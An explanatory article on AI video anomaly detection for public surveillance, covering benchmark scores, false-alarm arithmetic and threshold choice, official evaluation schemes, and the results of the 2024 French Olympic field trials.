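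The system correctly labelled 94% of clips from the same sources as its training data. The researchers then tested it on 50 normal clips, 50 clips of fights and 50 of vandalism from UCF-Crime, a public collection of surveillance videos. It labelled every normal clip correctly, but only 82% of the fights and 78% of the vandalism. Some of these errors would hardly matter to an operator, because the software only confused fights with vandalism. The published figures imply that it raised some kind of alert for 86 of the 100 incidents and missed 14. It mainly missed actions that were far from the camera or very short.

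The perfect result on normal clips is weaker evidence than it looks. A system that wrongly flags one normal clip in 50 on average would still have about a one-in-three chance of making no errors in a test of 50 clips.

A two-second clip can leave out what an operator most needs to know. A man dragging someone by the arm may be attacking them or pulling them out of the path of a car, and the operator may need to see what happened three seconds earlier to tell which. A fall lasts about a second, and if a passing van hides it, the next clip shows only someone lying on the ground. Software can instead look for the box it draws around a person changing from tall to wide, but this can miss a fall towards the camera, because the box may stay tall.

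Developers can reduce false alerts by requiring the same result in several consecutive frames. In Dumitru and Spînu's tests on fire and smoke, filters that included this check cut the number of harmless clips that caused an alert from 13 to 1 out of 25. The system still detected 23 of the 24 clips with fire or smoke. The check also delays alerts, by about two seconds for a fire and three for a weapon in another test. That hardly matters if a patrol takes minutes to arrive, but a weapon that is visible for only half a second may never trigger an alert.

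Good training examples are scarce. According to Xu and colleagues, researchers may have to record thousands of hours of video to capture a few serious incidents, and some, such as drunk driving, are too dangerous to stage. Many older collections used actors, who probably hold back their blows and stay in view. Videos from the internet show real incidents, but people tend to upload dramatic ones, and researchers then choose the clearest. Dumitru and Spînu started with about 4,800 links to possible vandalism videos and ended up with 614 usable clips. UCF-Crime also excludes videos in which the incident was unclear. Street cameras record many distant, half-hidden scuffles, so test results on these collections probably overstate how well the software would work on a city's cameras.

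### Learning what is abnormal

Because no city can collect examples of everything that might go wrong, early anomaly detectors were trained only on ordinary video. In one design, a network learned to compress frames and rebuild them. It was supposed to rebuild familiar scenes well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the size of the error served as an anomaly score. But ordinary life is also too varied to film completely. Sultani, Chen and Shah tested this design in *Real-world Anomaly Detection in Surveillance Videos* (2018) and found a false alarm rate of 27% on normal videos.

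Sultani and colleagues trained on incidents as well. They assembled UCF-Crime, a dataset of 1,900 videos totalling 128 hours. Half the videos are normal, and the rest each show one of 13 kinds of incident. Marking when each incident starts and ends takes a lot of work, so they labelled each training video only as a whole. For example, they might label a ten-minute video as containing a robbery without marking when it happened.

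Their method divides each video into 32 segments and gives every segment a score. During training, it compares a video that contains an incident with a normal one and calculates a loss, a number that training tries to make as small as possible:

l = max(0, 1 − maxᵢ f(aᵢ) + maxᵢ f(nᵢ)) + λ₁ Σᵢ (f(aᵢ) − f(aᵢ₊₁))² + λ₂ Σᵢ f(aᵢ)

- l is the loss for this pair of videos.
- aᵢ is segment number i of the video with an incident, and nᵢ is segment number i of the normal video.
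- f is the network's score for a segment, from 0 (normal) to 1 (anomalous).
- maxᵢ picks the highest score in a video, and Σᵢ adds up over its segments. The outer max(0, …) stops the first part from going below zero.
- λ₁ and λ₂ are small weights, both set to 0.00008.

The first part of the loss pushes the highest score in the incident video above the highest score in the normal one. The λ₁ part penalises sudden jumps in score between neighbouring segments, and the λ₂ part keeps most scores low, because incidents are usually short. The full training objective also penalises large network weights.

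In a small example with four segments per video instead of 32, the incident video scores 0.2, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.4, and the normal video scores 0.1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The first part of the loss is 1 − 0.7 + 0.5, or 0.8. The squared jumps in the incident video are 0.01, 0.16 and 0.09, which total 0.26, and its scores total 1.6. After multiplication by the weights, these two totals add only about 0.00015, so the loss is roughly 0.80. Training then raises the 0.7 and lowers the 0.5. If they reach 0.95 and 0.05, the first part falls to 0.10.

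This calculation doesn't check whether the segment scoring 0.7 shows the incident. If the segment instead shows a man waiting outside the pharmacy before the punch, training still raises its score. The method relies on hundreds of videos, in the hope that the incidents are what the high-scoring segments have in common.

The usual measure is the area under the curve, or AUC. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen frame from an incident scores higher than a randomly chosen normal frame, so guessing gives 50%. Sultani and colleagues reached 75.4% on UCF-Crime, compared with 65.5% for the best earlier method they tried. They also cut the false alarm rate on normal videos to 1.9%. Their software missed a night-time burglary because the scene was too dark, and gave high scores to insects in front of the lens and to a crowd watching a relay race.

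*A Survey of Single-Scene Video Anomaly Detection* (2020) objected that no training set can contain every kind of incident, since incidents are rare and change over time. This is a fair criticism of a method meant to catch unexpected events. But the results on normal videos show what can go wrong when a method is trained without examples of incidents, and cities mostly want to find familiar events such as fights and accidents.

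### What newer methods achieve

Newer methods have far surpassed the 2018 result. *MoG-VLM* (Dawoud, Zaheer and colleagues, 2026) compares recent methods on UCF-Crime and three other collections. Its own system, also called MoG-VLM, uses general-purpose models without training them on surveillance examples. The table also draws on *Rethinking Metrics and Benchmarks of Video Anomaly Detection* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), which reran ten earlier methods under the same conditions.

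| Collection | Test videos | Best AUC with special training | MoG-VLM's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCF-Crime | 290 surveillance videos | 91.1% | 84.3% |
| XD-Violence | 800 videos from films and YouTube | 95.9% | 91.9% |
| MSAD | 360 videos from 14 kinds of scene | 87.8% | 87.9% |
| ShanghaiTech | 107 videos from fixed cameras | 98.1% | 79.0% |

Liu and colleagues had already measured higher XD-Violence scores for several specially trained methods than Dawoud and colleagues later reported for their own. Dawoud and colleagues thought their result beat every specially trained method they knew of. Special training still helps on three of the four collections, but it makes no real difference on MSAD, which has the widest range of scenes.

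An AUC of 91% doesn't mean the software finds 91% of incidents. On UCF-Crime, MoG-VLM reached 94.8% for assaults but only 59.8% for shoplifting, which is not much better than guessing. Counting frames can also be misleading. Xu and colleagues imagine a test with two incidents of two frames each. One program finds both frames of one incident and misses the other incident, while a second program finds one frame of each. Both programs get the same detection score, although an operator would much prefer the one that found both incidents.

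A detector can also score highly without learning to recognise abnormal events. Liu and colleagues rearranged ShanghaiTech so that each place in the training videos appeared only in normal videos or only in abnormal ones. A detector trained on these scored 94.6% in new places. They then tested it in the training places, with abnormal events in the formerly normal places and normal activity in the formerly abnormal ones. Its score fell to 16%, far worse than guessing, because it had learned to recognise the places instead of the events.

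That test was deliberately extreme, so the researchers also tried one closer to normal use. They took still frames from UCF-Crime's incident videos and used a video generator to make 100 clips of people behaving normally in the same places. A detector called PEL wrongly flagged 0.5% of normal frames in the standard test and 56% of frames in the new clips. For another, UR-DMU, the rate rose from 1% to 18%. Oddities in the generated video may explain some of the increase. But training UR-DMU on labels for every frame cut its rate from 18% to 14%, and from 17% to zero at a stricter threshold, so vague labels are probably part of the cause. A city that trains a detector on recordings from its worst streets could end up with one that flags those streets even when people there are behaving normally.

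Live monitoring also depends on how early the software detects an event, which AUC ignores. Liu and colleagues therefore devised a measure from 0 to 1 that rewards early detection. On UCF-Crime, two methods with similar AUCs (83.5% and 82.0%) scored 0.48 and 0.76. In one road accident video, MoG-VLM missed the collision and gave high scores only to the footage afterwards of the victim lying on the ground. An investigator searching the recording would still find the accident, and an operator could still send an ambulance, but a similarly late alert would not help stop a fight.

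### Models that describe the scene

MoG-VLM takes one frame per second, or three when it measures unusually strong movement. A vision-language model writes a caption describing each frame, and a separate language model scores the caption from 0 to 1. If the score is above 0.5, the system examines the preceding frames more closely. In parallel, a video model describes longer stretches of footage, and the system combines the two sets of scores.

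*CoReVAD* (2026) takes a simpler approach and uses one model to give both a score and a description for every 30 frames. A description can make alerts easier to verify. An operator who reads "A man climbing through an office window" knows what to look for, whereas the software in the French trials didn't even mark the part of the picture that had triggered the alert. The description has to be specific, though, and *LATERN* (2026) tests whether explanations contain details of the event or only generic statements that something is abnormal. In MoG-VLM, the frame scores depend entirely on the captions, so a wrong caption helps to explain a false alert. But if the caption leaves out the hand in someone's bag, the language model can't take it into account.

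The main practical obstacle is the computing power required. MoG-VLM took 7.8 hours to process UCF-Crime's roughly ten hours of test videos on one A100, a data-centre processor. LAVAD, a vision-language system from 2024, took 34 hours. At MoG-VLM's speed, one processor can keep up with about 1.3 cameras, so the invented city with 400 cameras would need about 300 processors. Quiet streets would require somewhat less processing, but MoG-VLM would still have taken about six hours on the test videos without its closer analysis of moving or suspicious scenes. By contrast, Dumitru and Spînu's action recogniser takes about eight milliseconds to process a clip on a laptop, so in principle one laptop could check dozens of cameras every second.

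A common solution is to run a lightweight detector all the time and call a large model only when the detector flags something. *Cerberus* (2025) takes this approach after finding that a vision-language model took nearly twenty times as long as a lighter model. *ReactVAU* (2026) reports an average delay of 98 milliseconds per query on UCF-Crime, less than half the delay without this arrangement. About 43% of that test was anomalous, so the large model would run much less often on a real street. The drawback is that the large model never processes events that the detector misses.

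Detection software also has trouble with unfamiliar cameras. *Benchmarking Compact VLMs for Clip-Level Surveillance Anomaly Detection Under Weak Supervision* (2026) lists differences between cameras, scenes and locations among the persistent difficulties in real use. General-purpose models avoid some of these difficulties because they don't learn from a single set of surveillance videos, but their scores still vary between test sets. MoG-VLM's video model by itself scored 74% on UCF-Crime but only 62% on ShanghaiTech, where the abnormal events include skating and walking the wrong way. The models in these tests are small by current standards, and larger ones would probably describe scenes better but cost more to run. With either, a city would need to test the software on its own cameras, at night and in the rain, before relying on published scores.

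### Unusual, unlawful, dangerous or worth attention

Researchers use the word "anomaly" for events that are unusual, unlawful, dangerous or worth an operator's attention, and an event can be any one of these without being the others. The 13 categories in the UCF-Crime dataset mix these meanings. Arrests are normally lawful, and the police are already there. Road accidents are dangerous but often involve no crime. Shoplifting is a crime but can look exactly like shopping. An older dataset counted a wheelchair on a walkway as an anomaly because its training video contained only pedestrians, and a city that sent alerts on that basis would be singling out disabled people.

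Four ordinary street scenes show how far these ideas can diverge:

| Scene | Unusual? | Unlawful? | Dangerous? | Worth an operator's attention? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person running for a bus | On a quiet street | No | Rarely | No |
| Rough sleeper | Often not | Depends on local law | Perhaps to the sleeper | If they may need help |
| Calm pickpocket | Not visibly | Yes | Rarely | Yes |
| Street festival | Yes | No | If the crowd gets too dense | Mainly for crowding |

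Software that treats sudden movement as suspicious can wrongly flag someone out for a run. Training it on more examples of people running would reduce these false alarms, but might also make it less likely to flag someone running from an attacker.

Software that sends an alert when it detects a person lying on the ground can flag the same rough sleeper in a doorway every night. If staff know he sleeps there, the alert is correct but irrelevant. On a freezing night, or if he has collapsed, the same alert could save his life. The picture may look identical in each case, and the right response may be to call an outreach worker or an ambulance instead of the police.

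The pickpocket poses the opposite problem, since there may be almost nothing unusual to detect. People have trouble with such cases too. When Liu and colleagues had the incident videos in UCF-Crime relabelled, the annotators classed at least 30% of the stealing, shoplifting and burglary videos as normal. The researchers point out that it is hard to tell a thief taking a T-shirt from a member of staff doing so without knowing who works in the shop. Better software can't supply that information if the video doesn't contain it.

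A street festival would probably produce high anomaly scores all day, as the relay race did in 2018. Raising the threshold would stop the alerts but might also hide a dangerous crush. A density rule works better here because it measures crowding, the danger operators are worried about, and is unaffected by the music, costumes and closed road.

Whether an event deserves attention often depends on things outside the picture, such as opening hours, event permits and who is supposed to be there. A city can supply some of this information by choosing which events to detect, and where and when. The eight events in the French trials were mostly physical conditions, such as a person on the ground or in a closed area. In 2022 the French data protection authority warned that software for detecting suspicious or unlawful behaviour changes the degree of surveillance, according to a French Sénat report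 on the trials. Vision-language models make that warning easier to ignore, because an operator can type "suspicious person" as easily as "person on the track" and get a score for either.

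## False alarms, rare events and the choice of threshold

A detector can be right about almost every second of video and still send operators mostly false alerts. The events cities want to find are rare, and a thousand cameras record a thousand days of video every day. With that much ordinary video, even a tiny error rate can produce far more false alerts than there are real events.

### From recall to precision

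Precision depends on three quantities:

- e is the base rate, here the number of real events per camera-day (24 hours of video from one camera).
- r is recall, the share of those events that the software finds.
- f is the number of false alerts per camera-day.

Over N camera-days, the software raises N × r × e true alerts and N × f false ones. Precision is the number of true alerts divided by the total, so N cancels out:

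precision = (r × e) / (r × e + f)

When the number of false alerts (f) equals the number of events detected (recall r × events e), half the alerts are true. When f is much larger, precision is roughly r × e / f, so halving the false alerts roughly doubles precision. Choosing video in which events are twice as common has the same effect. Better recall helps much less, because a detector that already finds 80% of events can find at most a quarter more.

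Even a limit of one false alert per camera per day is hard to meet. Software that scores a clip every two seconds scores 43,200 clips per camera per day, so it can wrongly flag only about 0.002% of them. If it wrongly flagged 1%, each camera would produce 432 false alerts a day.

### A thousand cameras, watched live

Suppose a city runs such a detector on 1,000 cameras, and five events of the kind it looks for happen in view each day. With recall of 0.8, the software finds four of them. It also raises 1,000 false alerts, so precision is 4/1,004, or 0.4%. At 30 seconds per alert, checking all 1,004 takes about 8.4 hours. True and false alerts would be equal in number only if the whole network raised four false alerts a day, or one per camera every 250 days.

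A little over one shift of checking to find four events a day, or about two hours per event, could be worthwhile if the events are people on a railway track. However, alerts don't arrive evenly, because rain, headlights and closing-time crowds set off many cameras at once. If a third of the day's alerts arrive between ten and midnight, they bring nearly 168 minutes of checking in 120 minutes, so one operator who does nothing else will be about 48 minutes behind by midnight. An assault that triggers an alert at that point will be over long before the operator opens the alert.

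Correct but irrelevant alerts raise precision in the formula, but a city estimating its workload should count them with the false ones.

### Five camera-days, searched afterwards

If an investigator uses the same detector to look for one known assault on 20 cameras over six hours, the software searches 120 hours of footage, or five camera-days, and returns about five false results. The base rate is one event in five camera-days, 40 times as high as in the live case, because the investigator already knows that the event happened and roughly where and when.

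The investigator can also use a much looser threshold. The last column of the table is based on the assumptions that loosening it produces 100 times as many false results and raises recall to 0.95, and that the investigator needs only five seconds per clip. The review should be quick because the investigator only has to decide whether the clip shows the assault they are looking for, while an operator has to decide whether to send someone.

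| | Live monitoring | Search, same threshold | Search, looser threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video examined | 1,000 camera-days | 5 camera-days | 5 camera-days |
| False alerts or results | 1,000 | 5 | 500 |
| Precision | 0.4% | 14% | 0.2% |
| Time to check | 8.4 hours | 30 seconds | 42 minutes |

Precision is worse at the looser threshold than in the live case, but the search is still worthwhile because 42 minutes of checking replaces 120 hours of viewing, or 30 hours at four times normal speed. On the live network, the same threshold would produce 100,000 false alerts a day, and checking them would require about 35 people on duty around the clock.

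The search example assumes that the assault is on camera. Suppose there is only a 70% chance of that, and the search finds nothing. If recall is 0.9, the chance that the footage contains the assault is now (0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3), or about 19%. If recall is 0.5, the chance is 54%, and the investigator may have to watch the 120 hours after all. An empty result is therefore hard to interpret without a good estimate of recall, which users seldom have.

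It also assumes that the software returns short clips, but some tools might only point to a recording that contains a match. If the system stores video in 15-minute files, the investigator has 480 files, and 500 false results scattered at random would fall in about 65% of them. Watching those files would take about 78 hours.

The looser threshold is also harder to justify when the investigator is unsure of the date. A week of video from the same 20 cameras would produce 14,000 results at that threshold, which would take more than 19 hours to check. The investigator would do better to start with a strict threshold, which would give about 140 false results, and loosen it only if the first search found nothing useful.

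### What benchmark scores leave out

The area under the curve (AUC), the usual score for anomaly detectors, averages performance over every possible threshold, including those no control room could use. It therefore doesn't show how many alerts an operator will receive.

A detector with a higher AUC can raise far more false alerts. Suppose detector A scores 60% of incident clips above every normal clip and can't tell the other 40% from normal ones. Its AUC is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 80%, and it can flag that 60% with no false alerts. Detector B scores every incident clip above 95% of normal clips but below the remaining 5%, which gives it an AUC of 95%. To find any incidents, B needs a threshold so low that it also raises 2,160 false alerts per camera per day.

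Counting frames instead of alerts can also reverse the ranking of two detectors in practice. In *Perimeter Intrusion Detection by Video Surveillance*, Lohani, Crispim-Junior and colleagues (2022) compared two detectors on test video of people approaching a security fence. One detected people, and the other, which the researchers had developed, detected departures from normal video. The person detector had better precision and recall when the researchers counted frames. But it repeatedly lost the intruder and raised a new alert each time it found them again, so its precision was poor when the researchers counted alerts under British government rules. The researchers' own detector did well under those rules because it raised fewer alerts, mostly as intrusions began.

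For rare events, Lohani and colleagues recommend a precision-recall curve instead of the usual AUC, which makes false alerts more visible. However, precision measured on a test collection applies only to video with the same base rate. Dumitru and Spînu trained a weapon detector that had a precision of 94% on test images, about 80% of which contained a weapon. If each of those images held one weapon, 100 test images would give about 72 correct detections and just over four false ones. On 100,000 street images of which 100 show a weapon, the same error rates would give about 90 correct detections and 4,300 false ones, so precision would be about 2%. The real figure could be higher, since few street images show someone holding up a phone or wallet, and the finished system applies further checks.

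Test collections are often too short to measure false alerts at the rates a city needs. *MEVA* (2020), which introduces a collection of longer security video, criticises common datasets for using short clips centred on the activity. UCF-Crime has about ten hours of test video. If false alerts come at random, a detector that averages one false alert a day has a 66% chance of raising none in ten hours. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per day, testers need about three camera-days without a false alert. To show that it is below one per 250 days, they need about 750 such camera-days. A city with 1,000 cameras records 750 camera-days of video in 18 hours.

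### Misses at a fixed level of false alarms

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has long scored detectors by their misses and false alarms. When it planned the 2008 TRECVID event-detection test, it didn't know how future users would weigh the two errors, so it proposed a "surrogate application" with stated requirements. The resulting score was 0 for a perfect system and 1 for a system with no output, as Xu and colleagues explain. A detector could therefore score worse than a system with no output if its false alarms added more to the score than its correct detections removed.

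NIST's later evaluations, called ActEV (Activities in Extended Video), fix the level of false alarms and measure the misses. Lee, Fiscus and colleagues (2021), in *ActEV 2021 Sequestered Data Leaderboard (SDL) Evaluation Plan*, set out the rules for one round. Developers submitted software, and NIST ran it on video it had kept from them, including 144 hours from a training site where more than 100 actors performed. The 37 activities announced in advance ranged from opening a car boot to stealing an object. False alarms were measured by time:

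T = (1 / N) × Σᵢ max(0, Sᵢ − Rᵢ)

- T is the time-based false alarm rate for one activity.
- N is the number of frames in which the activity does not occur.
- Sᵢ is the number of detections that the software reports in frame i.
- Rᵢ is the number of real instances in frame i.

Suppose a ten-minute video contains a one-minute theft. The software marks that minute correctly but also reports a theft during 27 seconds when there is none. The false report covers 27 of the 540 seconds without a theft, so T is 0.05. If the software reported two thefts at once during those 27 seconds, T would be 0.10.

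The funding agency ranked software by the share of real instances it missed when T was 0.02. That level allows about 29 minutes of false detections per camera-day for each activity. On 1,000 live cameras, a single activity could produce 480 hours of false detections a day, enough to keep 20 people watching around the clock. In the five-camera-day investigation, it could produce 2.4 hours, compared with 120 hours of footage. A low miss rate at this level is therefore good evidence that software can help with search, but almost no evidence that it can provide useful live alerts. The measure suits the test's purpose, since the 2021 round focused on forensic analysis and NIST describes supporting criminal investigations as the main reason for ActEV.

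The total duration of false alarms also doesn't show how many there were. Twenty-nine minutes could be one long false alarm, which an operator can dismiss in a single check, or nearly 350 false alarms of five seconds each. NIST's *Draft ActEV SRL Eval Plan 2024* (2024) includes a rate of false alarms, which reflects an operator's workload more closely.

For its 2021 public leaderboard, NIST averaged the miss rate over all values of T from zero to a fixed limit. Software that missed 80% of instances over the lower half of that range and 50% over the upper half would score 0.65. Unlike the AUC, this average excludes performance at false alarm levels above the limit, but the limit still has to be low enough for the intended job.

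### What a miss cost in the British trials

The Home Office scheme, known as i-LIDS, dealt with the two jobs by changing the weight α in its formula for combining recall and precision. What α means is easier to see when the formula uses counts:

F = (1 + α)T / ((1 + α)T + A + αM)

Here T is the number of true alerts, A the number of false alarms and M the number of missed events. Each missed event counts as much as α false alarms. The Home Office set different weights for four kinds of event:

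| Event | α for live alerts | α for recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Bag left for over 60 seconds after its owner leaves the area | 0.35 | 35 |
| Person going through a watched doorway | 0.5 | 24 |
| Vehicle stopped for over 60 seconds in a no-parking zone | 0.55 | 60 |
| Person between two security fences | 0.65 | 75 |

The official scoring treated missing a person between the fences as equal to 75 false alarms for recordings, but to less than one for live alerts. The low weight for live alerts is surprising for a security fence. Lohani and colleagues, by contrast, treat a missed intrusion as a major failure and say that designers accept some false alarms to avoid it. The official weights make more sense if frequent false alarms lead operators to neglect the system altogether. The Home Office guide gives the weight for recordings as 75, but the figure in Lohani and colleagues' paper works out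 at about 0.75, which would make the two jobs look almost identical.

The scheme's timing rules also affected the scores. Software had ten seconds from the start of an event to raise an alarm, and any later alarm counted as false. Lohani and colleagues object that if an intruder stays for an hour, an alarm in the eleventh second still shows the operator a real intruder. They propose ignoring late alarms during a real intrusion. Their rule is a fairer measure of detection, but it leaves out some of the operator's work, because software that raises 50 alerts about the same intruder gets the same score as software that raises one.

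A good i-LIDS score didn't guarantee a manageable number of alerts on a street, because the score depended on precision, which depends on the base rate of events in the test video. Each set of test video, which the Home Office distributed until November 2014, lasted about 24 hours and included staged events. Suppose a set contained 100 intrusions, and a detector found 80 of them and raised nine false alarms. With α at 0.65, it would score 0.86, well above the 0.7 that developers needed to apply for an official evaluation. On 1,000 similar cameras, the same detector would raise about 9,000 false alarms a day.

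### Setting the threshold

A city choosing a threshold should consider the checking time for each extra event found, because the average over all events can hide it. Suppose that lowering the threshold on the 1,000-camera network finds one more event every two days and adds 3,000 false alerts a day. The average checking time per event found rises from about two hours to seven, but each extra event takes 50 hours. The city might accept that for a weapon but not for a badly parked van, so it makes little sense to use one threshold for every kind of event.

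One threshold for every camera may not work. A camera facing a tree or a busy bus stop can produce hundreds of alerts while others produce none. Raising the threshold on that camera alone can remove many of its alerts. The software may then miss more events there, but detection on the other cameras won't change.

### Persistence, cooldowns and fewer cameras

Requiring an event to persist over several frames works best against brief, random errors. Suppose software checks one frame a second and wrongly flags 1% of frames, or 864 a day per camera. If the errors are independent, requiring three flagged frames in a row reduces this to about one false alert every 12 days. But if a tenth of the errors come from something that stays in place, such as a shadow shaped like a person, about 86 wrong frames a day will still pass the check.

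Dumitru and Spînu found that combining number-plate readings from several video frames raised the number of clips read correctly from 22 to 27 out of 33. The software misread the remaining plates in almost every frame, for instance taking a 5 for an S, so using more frames could not correct those errors. For fire and smoke, requiring detections to persist cut false alarms to one in a test of 25 harmless clips, but with so few clips the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from well under 1% to about 20%.

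Filters that examine only one frame can remove real events along with false alarms. In the same study, checks on score, size and colour cut false fire and smoke alarms on still images from 19.4% to 8.9%, but they also cut detection from 89.7% to 53.6%. More than half of the real fires and smoke they rejected failed the colour check. The researchers intended these filters to work alongside checks over time, so the result doesn't describe the whole system.

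After an alert, a cooldown stops the software from sending another about the same thing for a set time. If a fight lasts ten minutes, a five-second cooldown still allows 120 alerts, while a five-minute cooldown allows two. The longer cooldown could also hide a second fight on the same camera. Dumitru and Spînu reduce this risk by applying cooldowns separately to each camera, type of event and subject, so an alert for a knife does not block one for a pistol. Separating alerts by subject is harder for fights, because their action recogniser labels the whole scene without identifying who is fighting.

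Running the detector on fewer cameras or for fewer hours raises the base rate. Suppose the city monitors only 50 cameras for six hours a night, and two of the day's five events happen there. The detector then covers 12.5 camera-days, so it produces 12.5 false alerts and, on average, 1.6 true ones. Precision rises from 0.4% to about 11%, and checking the alerts takes seven minutes, but the city gives up automatic detection of the other three events. Busy streets may also produce more false alerts than quiet ones. If these cameras produced five times as many, precision would be only 2.5%. If the city chose the 50 cameras using past police records, it would concentrate attention on places that police already watched closely.

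### Whether a second model makes the same mistakes

Another remedy is to have a second model check each alert before it reaches the operator. Because this model examines about 1,000 clips a day instead of 1,000 continuous feeds, it can be much larger. Suppose it accepts 90% of true alerts and 5% of false ones. The operator then receives 3.6 true alerts and 50 false ones a day, which take 27 minutes to check. Precision rises to about 7%, while overall recall falls from 80% to 72%.

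The 5% figure is doubtful because a developer may have measured it on ordinary video, while the checker receives only clips that another model has already misclassified, such as two friends hugging in poor light. If the checker also misclassifies half of these clips, 500 false alerts remain and checking them still takes more than four hours. Shared mistakes are likely when both models were trained on similar footage, and unavoidable when the picture doesn't contain enough information to tell a hug from a fight.

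Misses that the checker shares with the detector do not lower recall. If the checker fails only on dark, distant events that the detector had already missed, it removes no true alerts, and recall stays at 80%. The best checker would therefore miss the same real events as the detector but wrongly accept different harmless ones.

A second check on an alert is more likely to help if it uses different evidence than if it runs a different model on the same pictures. A second camera angle can show whether someone is on the track or only in front of it. A thermal camera is not affected by shadows, but Lohani and colleagues report that it costs at least six times as much as a colour camera, and it works poorly when a person and the background are at nearly the same temperature. Before relying on any checker, a city can run it on saved alerts from its own cameras and count separately how many false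 alerts and how many true alerts it rejects.

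## What field trials of live alerts found

In 2024, four French organisations tested detection software at 33 public events, using about 800 cameras, and an official committee published the results. The software was fairly good at spotting people in closed areas and poor at spotting abandoned bags. Very few alerts of either kind led anyone to intervene. Some were wrong, many were correct but of no use to the operator, and during the Olympics a police officer was usually already nearby.

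### What the law allowed

Several French cities, including Nice and Marseille, had bought video analysis software before any law dealt with it. The CNIL and the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court and the government's legal adviser, considered that only parliament could authorise such systems. Parliament did so in the Olympics law of 19 May 2023, as an experiment ending on 31 March 2025. The law allowed the software to run only in real time, and only to protect sporting, recreational or cultural events at particular risk of terrorism or serious harm to people. The prefect, the state's local representative, had to approve each use, and each approval lasted a month at most.

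A decree limited detection to eight kinds of event: abandoned objects, weapons, fires, crowd movements, overcrowding, people on the ground after a fall, people or vehicles in closed areas, and people or vehicles going the wrong way. The law banned face recognition and all other biometric identification. The software also couldn't search for people by their clothes, so when it reported an abandoned bag, it couldn't be used to look for the owner.

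These limits ruled out some harmless uses. During the Games, a stone marten damaged fibre-optic cables on three successive nights. Before they knew the cause, the Paris police considered using the software to detect when the culprit approached, but they decided that the law probably didn't cover this and that the paperwork would take too long. Staff identified the animal by watching the video themselves.

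The government bought the software through a single national contract. Wintics supplied the Paris police and the transport operators SNCF and RATP, and Videtics supplied Cannes, the only town that took part. The results therefore mostly describe Wintics's product as it stood in 2024. The government also excluded software that keeps learning from the cameras it is connected to, so any improvement during the trial had to come mainly from better settings and more experienced users. By early January 2025 the contract had cost about €880,000.

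The Comité d'évaluation had a group of independent members, including members of parliament, lawyers and computer scientists, and a second group representing the police, transport operators and other users. Both groups approved the technical findings. Only the independent members judged how well the users had informed the public.

### Setting up the cameras and checking the alerts

Before each event, the users and the supplier drew detection zones and set limits for each camera, with an interior ministry official supervising. Cannes had only four days for this before its film festival in May 2024, and RATP had only ten before the Olympics. The users did this work in fine weather and had to switch some cameras off when heavy rain fell at the start of the Games.

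The users needed fixed views because a zone is useless once the camera moves. Cannes has 997 cameras, but most are steerable, and it used only 17. The Paris police mostly installed temporary cameras, often fewer than ten at a site, and could not position them as carefully as permanent ones.

Some users set strict alert thresholds to avoid bothering their operators. A typical rule for overcrowding required more than ten people at a density above five per square metre. For crowd movements, RATP set the speed threshold so high that it received no alerts at all during the Olympics. A low number of false alerts for these events is therefore weak evidence that the software can recognise them.

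The four organisations also checked alerts differently. SNCF sent them to its usual video operators, who could look at any of 11,000 station cameras in the Paris region to work out what had happened. RATP used a separate room, where staff checked doubtful alerts in pairs before involving the security command post. Paris police operators worked at dedicated consoles and had to log alerts by hand in a spreadsheet. They asked for a sound with each alert so they would not have to keep looking at the screen.

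In Cannes, the decree allowed only municipal police officers to check alerts, not the civilian staff who normally watched the town's cameras and knew them well. For the festival, the town put one officer per shift in a separate room, which took officers off the street during one of its busiest fortnights.

### The results

The table gives the main counts from the Comité d'évaluation. The Paris police kept no statistics during the Olympics because officers were not yet using the software enough, so their figures come from the Paralympics.

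| User and occasion | Event | Correct alerts | False alerts | Relevant or useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RATP, Olympics | Person in a closed area | 1,222 | 324 | 11 |
| RATP, Olympics | Abandoned object | 42 | 151 | 2 |
| RATP, Olympics | Overcrowding | 305 | 41 | 1 |
| SNCF, Olympics | Abandoned object | 102 | 168 | 21 |
| Paris police, Paralympics | Overcrowding | 359 | 42 | 55 across all four events |
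| Paris police, Paralympics | Wrong direction | 21 | 0 | See above |
| Paris police, Paralympics | Fire | 4 | 3 | See above |
| Paris police, Paralympics | Crowd movement | 2 | 0 | See above |
| Cannes, film festival | All events | No count | No count | None of 37,194 needed a field response |

The figures in the last column use different standards. RATP's 14 relevant alerts are the ones its checkers passed to the command post. SNCF counted any object worth a check, such as a suitcase or an opaque rubbish bag, even if nobody had to act. The Paris police counted detections that the command room acted on. SNCF's 21 relevant objects therefore don't show that its system was more useful than RATP's.

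Correct and false alerts are easier to compare. At RATP, 79% of alerts for closed areas and 88% for overcrowding were correct, but only 22% for abandoned objects were. The software analysed up to 300 RATP cameras at a time for 20 days. If it ran on all 300 every day, each camera produced a false alert about once every 12 days, which a team of checkers could manage.

SNCF had similar results. Over six events and 56 days, 74% of its closed-area alerts were correct, compared with 33% of its abandoned-object alerts. The company also reported that more than 80% of its Olympic alerts were correct, but its other figures imply that at most 78% were. It counted 233 false closed-area alerts over the six events, and only 179 closed-area alerts, correct or false, came from outside the Olympics, so at least 54 of the false ones came during the Games. Adding the 168 false object alerts gives at least 222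 errors among the 989 Olympic alerts.

Abandoned objects were hard to detect because stations are full of things that stay still. Of SNCF's 168 false alerts, 94 were for station furniture and 35 for puddles, reflections and changes in light. At the Gare du Nord, staff had added furniture for the Games after the setup. The software also missed abandoned bags when a stranger stood next to them. More seriously, it sometimes mistook people sitting still, including homeless people, for objects.

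The software performed worst at detecting fires and falls. It mistook flashing lights, illuminated signs and fountains at sunrise for fires. During setup, the Paris police gave up on detecting falls because the software confused people with objects of a similar size. In Cannes, it reported a pavement as a fallen person.

### Correct alerts that nobody needed

At RATP, 1,222 alerts correctly reported someone in a closed area, and checkers passed 11 of them to the command post. The software detected anyone who entered, including RATP's own staff in the tunnels. In Cannes, on a small scale, the people its operators identified in closed areas were also all staff, in this case security guards from the festival building. For SNCF, 81 of the 102 correct object alerts were for cleaning and maintenance equipment such as buckets and brooms.

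Removing the 324 false closed-area alerts at RATP would have cut the checkers' closed-area workload by only a fifth. Almost all the rest came from correct but irrelevant alerts, which better detection would not have prevented.

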